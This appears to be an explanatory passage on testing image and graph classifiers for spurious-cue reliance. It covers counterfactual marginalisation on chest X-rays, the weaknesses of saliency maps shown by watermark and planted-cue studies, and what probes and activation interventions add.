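If lowered weights were the only control, the training would seem to do no harm. With edited copies and a strong consistency loss, the model both ignored the harmless attachment and got the lowered weight right on 98.9% of correctly solved graphs, up from 97.0%. The two-link control shows that the model had learned to give less attention to attached material, whether or not it mattered.

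Dong and Qin conclude that a control should have the same form as the training edit. This is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't isolate the form of the edit as the cause, because the two-link attachments also used unusually light connecting links, and the test included only attachments that changed the answer. The contrast was also weaker on larger graphs. On graphs with 64 points, strong consistency training on edited copies reduced responses to lowered weights too, from 95.3% to 84.0%.

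For a bird classifier trained on swapped backgrounds, a control of the same form would paste in a bird of the other class using the same cut-and-paste tool. A classifier that has learned to ignore anything with pasted edges would fail this test, but it might pass one that used an unedited photograph of the other class.

### Averaging over counterfactuals

Some factors, such as a patient's age and sex in a chest X-ray, affect most of the image, so a tester can't cut them out or paste them in. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used a causal image generator to test classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. The generator produced 16 versions of each X-ray, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90, while keeping its estimate of the patient's other characteristics fixed.

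Let $g(x)$ be the predicted probability of disease and $\tilde x_i(a)$ the version of patient $i$'s image with age and sex $a$. The marginalised prediction is the average

$$\bar p_i = \mathbb{E}_a\big[g(\tilde x_i(a))\big].$$

One of their measures is the loss of this average prediction, and another is the average of the 16 separate losses. The two can differ a lot, because averaging the predictions first lets a confident mistake cancel against a confident correct answer. Suppose a classifier gives a sick patient a 0.9 probability of being sick in the male versions and 0.1 in the female ones. The average prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, while the average loss is 1.20.

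To see whether these measures detect bias, they created three series of increasingly biased classifiers. In one series, they added a fixed amount to every female patient's score. In the other two, they removed training images so that sex or age predicted the disease. Their ordinary test set had equal disease rates across sexes and age groups.

As the amount added for female patients grew, the ordinary loss barely changed until the last step, going from 0.444 to 0.445, 0.443 and then 0.502. The average counterfactual loss rose at every step, from 0.594 to 0.724, 0.771 and 0.919. The three series contain nine steps towards greater bias. Averaged over repeated runs, the ordinary loss rose on 6.33 of these steps, the loss of the average prediction on 8.33 and the average counterfactual loss on 8.66. The last two had a smaller advantage on a second collection of X-rays, where the ordinary loss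 rose on 7.00 steps, the loss of the average prediction on 8.33 and the average counterfactual loss on 8.00.

Ibrahim and colleagues also counted how often changing age and sex moved a prediction across the decision threshold. This test needs no diagnoses, so a hospital could run it on unlabelled images. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, 14.3% of decisions changed for the classifier with no deliberately added bias, and 24.3% changed for the one with the most. Part of the 14.3% may reflect genuine reliance on age or sex, and part may come from the generator altering other features, including signs of disease. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing classifiers than to certifying one as invariant. If the same generator also made the training edits, its errors would affect both training and testing.

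### What saliency maps and probes add

All these tests change the input and observe the output. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that contributed to a prediction, were a poor substitute on ImageNet-9, where a model's focus on the object was only weakly related to its accuracy on misleading backgrounds.

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues gives a more direct reason for caution. They applied five common saliency methods to the networks in the table above. When a watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance, whether the network relied on watermarks, had learned that they were irrelevant or had never seen one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Between the two groups trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had predicted the class explained at most 3%. The maps often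 resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in X-rays and dog photographs: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Saliency maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it, and they were unreliable for blur. In a study with 200 people, none of the explanations led participants to reject a faulty model unless they were told which cues to look for. Even then, only one method worked. It measures whether moving the network's internal activations towards a concept such as "stripes" raises the score of a class.

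Other results are more encouraging. *Hide and Seek* (2026) strengthened a planted cue step by step, and the importance its method gave to the real content fell along with accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that importance inside a planted patch rose as the patch became more common in training. In both cases the experimenters knew the cue and varied it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares models statistically over a whole dataset instead of inspecting single maps, which at least provides a baseline for how much importance a region receives anyway.

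A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a factor, such as the hospital, from a model's internal activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model's answer may not depend on it. Even when a probe fails, the information may be there in a form it can't detect. Changing the activations gives stronger evidence about what the answer depends on. When Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads in a language model to the values they had without a hint, most of the errors caused by the hint disappeared, so the hint must have acted largely through those heads.

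Internal analysis also helps researchers decide what to test. *From What to How* (2025) looked for components inside CLIP that had an unexpectedly strong influence on confident predictions. People then inspected the flagged components and found more than 220 likely failures, including spurious visual cues and confusion over words such as "crane". The researchers checked their suspicions on images by measuring how well CLIP distinguished the true class from images containing only the distractor.
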